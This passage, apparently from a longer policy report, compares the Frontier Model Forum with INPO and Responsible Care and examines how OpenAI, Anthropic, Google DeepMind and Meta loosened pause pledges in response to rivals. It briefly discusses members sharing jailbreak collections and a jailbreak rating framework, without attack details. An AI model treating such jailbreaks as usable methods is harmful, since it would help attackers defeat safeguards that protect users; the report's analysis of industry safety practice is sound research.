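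The second, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, covered about 3,000 plants. It found that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. This implies that members' plants had about 1.3 accidents per 100 a year and would have had about 4.3 without the programme.

Both results could be right. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so managers gain by preventing it, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this explains the difference, an association can spread a practice without inspections when its members benefit from it, but needs some means of enforcement when the benefits go to other people. Hausman's results fit this explanation too, since the new owners profited from keeping their reactors running.

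In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so a company was no longer the only judge of its own progress. But the auditors certify that a company has procedures and follows them, and a company with good procedures can still pollute heavily. The data in these three studies end before certification began, so they cannot show whether it changed members' emissions or accident rates.

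### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that these were still the six members (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Forum has announced no new members since then.

The association's youngest member is Anthropic, founded in 2021. Moonshot and the research start-ups are not members. Neither are xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three companies that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

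Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the models' risks, and show that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, although Grok 4.6 would probably meet the Forum's definition of a frontier model. The cost is unlikely to deter a well-funded start-up. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists revenue of $3 million for fiscal 2025, an average of $500,000 per member. xAI might have more trouble with the requirement on safety reviews, because no safety test is publicly known to have delayed one of its models. It is not publicly known whether xAI has applied.

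These criteria limit how much the Forum can change newcomers. INPO could press Philadelphia Electric to improve when the company was running Peach Bottom badly, because it was already a member. The Forum asks companies to show good practice before they join, so it has no influence over a careless developer that doesn't want to join.

### Do members behave better?

The members do better than the other signatories in their written safety policies. All six members signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework, while six of the fourteen other signatories published one. METR's common elements appear 53 times out of a possible 54 across the members' frameworks, and 36 times across the other six. Stelling and colleagues' scores average 24% for members and 14% for the others.

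Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found a similar pattern. They scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The six members took the top six places with scores of at least 60%, compared with an average of 53% for all sixteen.

Membership may not be the cause, however. The White House obtained the first promises from seven companies in July 2023. Six of them are now the Forum's only members, and the seventh was Inflection. Companies that committed early may have cared more about safety or had more staff to work on it. The scoring also creates some of the link, since two indicators cover taking part in a forum or similar mechanism for sharing information.

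Wang and colleagues found that companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, which had been a member for seven months. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, so a zero does not prove that it had none.

The timing of members' frameworks is also weak evidence of the Forum's influence. Amazon and Meta published theirs after they joined, but the Seoul deadline explains this as well as membership does.

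### What members share

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, and about threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. The agreement also covers dangerous abilities that members find in their models, including abilities relevant to weapons or cyberattacks. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures.

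A jailbreak that works on Claude may also work on GPT, so a company could learn about an attack from this exchange instead of from its own users. The exchange also resembles the part of Responsible Care that seems to have worked, because fixing a jailbreak protects a company's own product and reputation. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has not published how often each company contributes, so a member could take more than it gives without outsiders noticing.

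Newcomers do not receive this information. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, but it has not announced any participants. Including Chinese companies would be difficult. Meserole told Congress that companies needed clearer guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law. He also described the large-scale, unauthorised distillation of American models as a security threat. Members therefore want to protect themselves against companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which are accused of such distillation.

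The Forum has reached newcomers more easily through work that anyone can use. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026, on subjects such as biological thresholds and outside assessments. A start-up can read them without joining. The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which paid for work on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. xAI, which does not belong to the Forum, used that test in its safety framework.

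### Which nuclear features the Forum has

The table compares INPO with what the Forum has made public.

| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every US nuclear operator | Six developers, none founded after 2021 |
| Common standards | Yes, and inspectors apply them | Published guidance, with each member writing its own framework |
| Inspection by peers | Every plant | None announced |
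| Grades that other chief executives see | Yes | None announced |
| Cost of a poor grade | Higher insurance costs | None |
| Exchange of information about problems | Yes | Yes, voluntary |
| Regulator behind it | NRC, which can shut a plant | The EU can restrict a model's market access; no equivalent US law |

The Forum has not announced sanctions against any member, and its membership criteria list no penalty for breaking them. It made no public response when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training, or when a watchdog accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards in its framework, though it may have responded privately. INPO also keeps its criticism of particular plants confidential, but outsiders know that it inspects them and what consequences can follow.

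Tough enforcement by the Forum is less likely because of who oversees it. Its overseers are representatives of its members, and in the annual report they were mostly heads of policy or responsible AI. Control by members does not by itself make an association weak, since INPO's board also consists of industry executives. But James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed the involvement of chief executives first among the reasons INPO works. A policy director criticized by other members of the Forum would still have to persuade the chief executive to delay a release.

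The Frontier Model Forum has recently created a common rating system for attacks rather than companies. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how to score a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do and how easily others could find and use it. If members let independent testers apply the ratings to their models and showed the results to one another's chief executives, the Forum would have something close to INPO's grades. So far, the Forum plans only to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

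Peer inspection would be harder in AI because of competition. Most utilities had a local monopoly when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing an engineer from another state how they ran a reactor. An OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic's training systems could learn things worth billions of dollars. But INPO continued its inspections after electricity markets opened to competition, and AI developers could use independent evaluators instead of rivals' staff. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside evaluators already provide some of the necessary access, though OpenAI arranged them itself rather than through the Forum.

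AI developers share one of the conditions that led to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A catastrophe caused by any company's model could bring strict rules for all of them, including those with good safety records. Members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore have a reason to care how xAI or DeepSeek tests its models. Nuclear operators faced the same danger and subjected their whole industry to inspection, but the Forum has no authority over developers outside it.

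## Do newcomers weaken the practices of established developers?

Newcomers can influence established developers as well as copy them. A company that sees a rival release a dangerous model with few safeguards may decide that its own safeguards are no longer worth keeping. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all rewrote their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four weakened or dropped promises to pause if a model came close to posing an unacceptable risk.

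### What the companies changed

OpenAI added a section to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's reason was that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the danger.

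Another passage has no such conditions. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. Rivals can therefore affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient, though not whether it considers a model dangerous in biology, because it judges that against a fixed 2021 baseline.

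Anthropic went further in February 2026. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It later clarified that it was still free to pause.

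Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by GovAI, that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. But stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, became recommendations for the whole industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead.

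In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google DeepMind also takes rivals' safeguards into account. The company reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if that protection matches what others apply to comparable models. Google DeepMind attaches none of OpenAI's conditions to this passage. It argues that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant organisations adopt them.

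Meta's rules changed less than the new wording suggests. In its first framework, Meta (2025) gave the instruction "Stop development" for models at the "critical" level and "Do not release" for those at the "high" level. The 2026 version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". But the old rules already allowed Meta to resume work once it had found adequate safeguards, and the new ones allow it to continue only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

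The new version is stricter in one way. Meta used to assign a model to the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a test that is hard to meet once a rival's model can do the same. Meta now mostly asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and for several kinds of cyberattack it uses what would be feasible without frontier AI as the baseline. Rivals' models therefore have less effect on how Meta classifies its own. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous".

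The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost". They argued that it had weakened safety frameworks across the industry, and that developers who relax their rules when competitors do less encourage a race to the bottom. The second criticism fits Google DeepMind best, because OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the rival it was reacting to on safety, and Meta gave less weight to what rivals do.

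### How relative standards fall

Suppose three developers have equally capable models and keep their safeguards at levels 8, 7 and 3 on a ten-point scale. If each accepts any risk that a rival's model already poses, the first two may drop to 3, even if neither believes level 3 is safe. The table shows the lowest levels that different rules would allow.

| Rule | First developer | Second | Third | Average |
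|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Match the weakest rival | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Stay one level above the weakest rival | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.7 |
| The first developer never goes below 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A law requires 5 from everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A law requires 5 from the first two only | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.3 |

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival resembles the third row, and it prevents very little of the fall. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent more, depending on which models attackers target. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed against a model at level 8, 30% against one at level 7 and 70% against one at level 3. If attackers divide their efforts equally among the three, 40% of attacks succeed overall. After the first two developers drop to level 3, 70% succeed, an increase that the condition would forbid. But if all the attackers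 were already using the least protected model, 70% would succeed both before and after the drop, and the condition would allow it. Attackers are less likely to have moved to that model if it is also the least capable.

A law that sets a minimum of 5 for every developer raises the third from 3 to 5, but the first two may still fall to 5. If the law exempts the third developer, as the revenue test in California's SB 53 could, it only limits how far the other two fall. SB 53 also doesn't set a minimum, so even a large developer could drop to 3 if it disclosed the change.

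Customers can discourage a company from weakening its safeguards if they notice the difference. If each level of safeguards costs 2 units a year, dropping from level 8 to level 3 saves 10 units a year. The first developer would keep its safeguards if it expected to lose more than that in business. Liability gives a company a reason to keep its safeguards even if customers don't notice the difference. If each extra level prevents 3 units of expected damages a year, it saves more than it costs, whatever rivals do. Liability is less reliable for catastrophes, because victims may be unable to trace the harm to a model, and no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

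A pledge that ignores rivals, such as Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing biological protections, gives the result in the fourth row. For its most capable future models, however, Anthropic promised to match its competitors' protections only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. One company at level 3 would release Anthropic from this promise, and so would a company that kept its test results private, because Anthropic would then lack the evidence. A secretive newcomer could therefore release Anthropic from it even if the newcomer's safeguards were good, but only if the newcomer had developed, or would soon develop, such a model.

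Anthropic also included a rule for strengthening its safeguards in response to competitors. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

### Did newcomers cause the changes?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not name DeepSeek, xAI or any other newcomer when they explained the role of rivals. OpenAI mentioned "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models", but as a reason to share its safety work. Anthropic was preparing for a situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies continued, rather than responding to a particular release. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

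The idea of an exception for rivals also predates most newcomers' track records. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer, as Williams and Freund point out. xAI had started training its first model only the month before. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the exception to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, three months later.

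Competition among the established developers is a better explanation. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company's statement to Business Insider cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. OpenAI and Google could overtake Anthropic during a pause of a few weeks, but a company several months behind could not, even though it could release a dangerous model. OpenAI may also have wanted to move faster for its own reasons. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's 2025 update came shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

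Some of the reasons do not depend on who the rivals are. Anthropic (2026) found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The safeguards planned for later levels were also a difficulty. A report from RAND, a research organisation, had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

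The old policy may also have discouraged Anthropic from being honest about whether a model had crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic would have faced these problems even if no new company had entered the field since 2023.

The best evidence that newcomers affect established developers comes from later proposals for a joint pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. Most of the Chinese companies that would have to agree, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, are newcomers. Their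 refusal to join would make a pause less likely, even if they released nothing reckless.

Newcomers may also put pressure on established developers' sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a critic that competitors advertised looser restrictions on biology to win customers from Anthropic. The blog thezvi reprinted his reply in October 2026. He named no company, though xAI makes a similar appeal by promising never to switch users to a weaker model. Anthropic kept its biology filters anyway, even though they also block many legitimate researchers.

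There is clearer evidence that a later adopter influenced an established developer, but the adopter was Meta. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its criteria for choosing which risks to track drew partly on Meta's framework, published two months earlier. Both companies required a risk to be plausible, new, very severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework because it did not fit the criteria. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both that decision and the new clause about rivals.

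Whatever caused the changes, they brought the established developers closer to the companies that followed them. Several later adopters had never set conditions for halting development, so they had no such promise to withdraw. A newcomer can now match Anthropic's policy more easily, but the commitment it inherits will be weaker. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat to excuse their own without adopting its new transparency measures.

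### What became stronger

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a model card, it assesses the overall risk from all the company's public models and from internal models that pose significant extra risks, and gives the company's reasons for continuing. If the decision to continue depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress on them.

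Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and Anthropic has removed a lot of important information from the public version. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request other reviews and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). These reviews can produce real criticism. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methods behind one Risk Report in October 2026, though it agreed that the risk was low.

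Google DeepMind added thresholds for significant harm, below its existing ones for severe harm, and raised its security standard to cover threats from insiders and well-funded criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomed both changes but found that the company still did not explain when or how it would involve outside experts. Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers, promised assessments of internal use, and gave a numerical example of its standards for release. On one test of biological weapons questions, a model must give safe answers at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% under typical attacks. The second figure is low, but outsiders can check it. xAI, by contrast, removed its numerical limits two months later.

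Anthropic also held back its strongest models. In February 2026, the month it dropped its pause pledge, it had Mythos-class models, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Amodei said the company gave them only to selected partners for defensive work until June, when stronger safeguards were ready, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. This is the company's own account, and thezvi suspects that other considerations forced some of the decisions that put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a developer that simply matched its least cautious rival would have released the models sooner.

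No newcomer is publicly known to have adopted Anthropic's Risk Reports or the outside reviews of them. xAI has promised yearly risk assessments, but not a public report of this kind. xAI and Mistral may already be writing something similar for regulators, since both signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and Williams and Freund found that the Risk Reports broadly match what the Code requires companies to submit. Outsiders cannot compare any such documents with Anthropic's.

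Mistral has come closest to restricted release by planning to give security partners early access to Large 4. But it published the weights 23 days after the preview opened, whereas Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models restricted for about four months.
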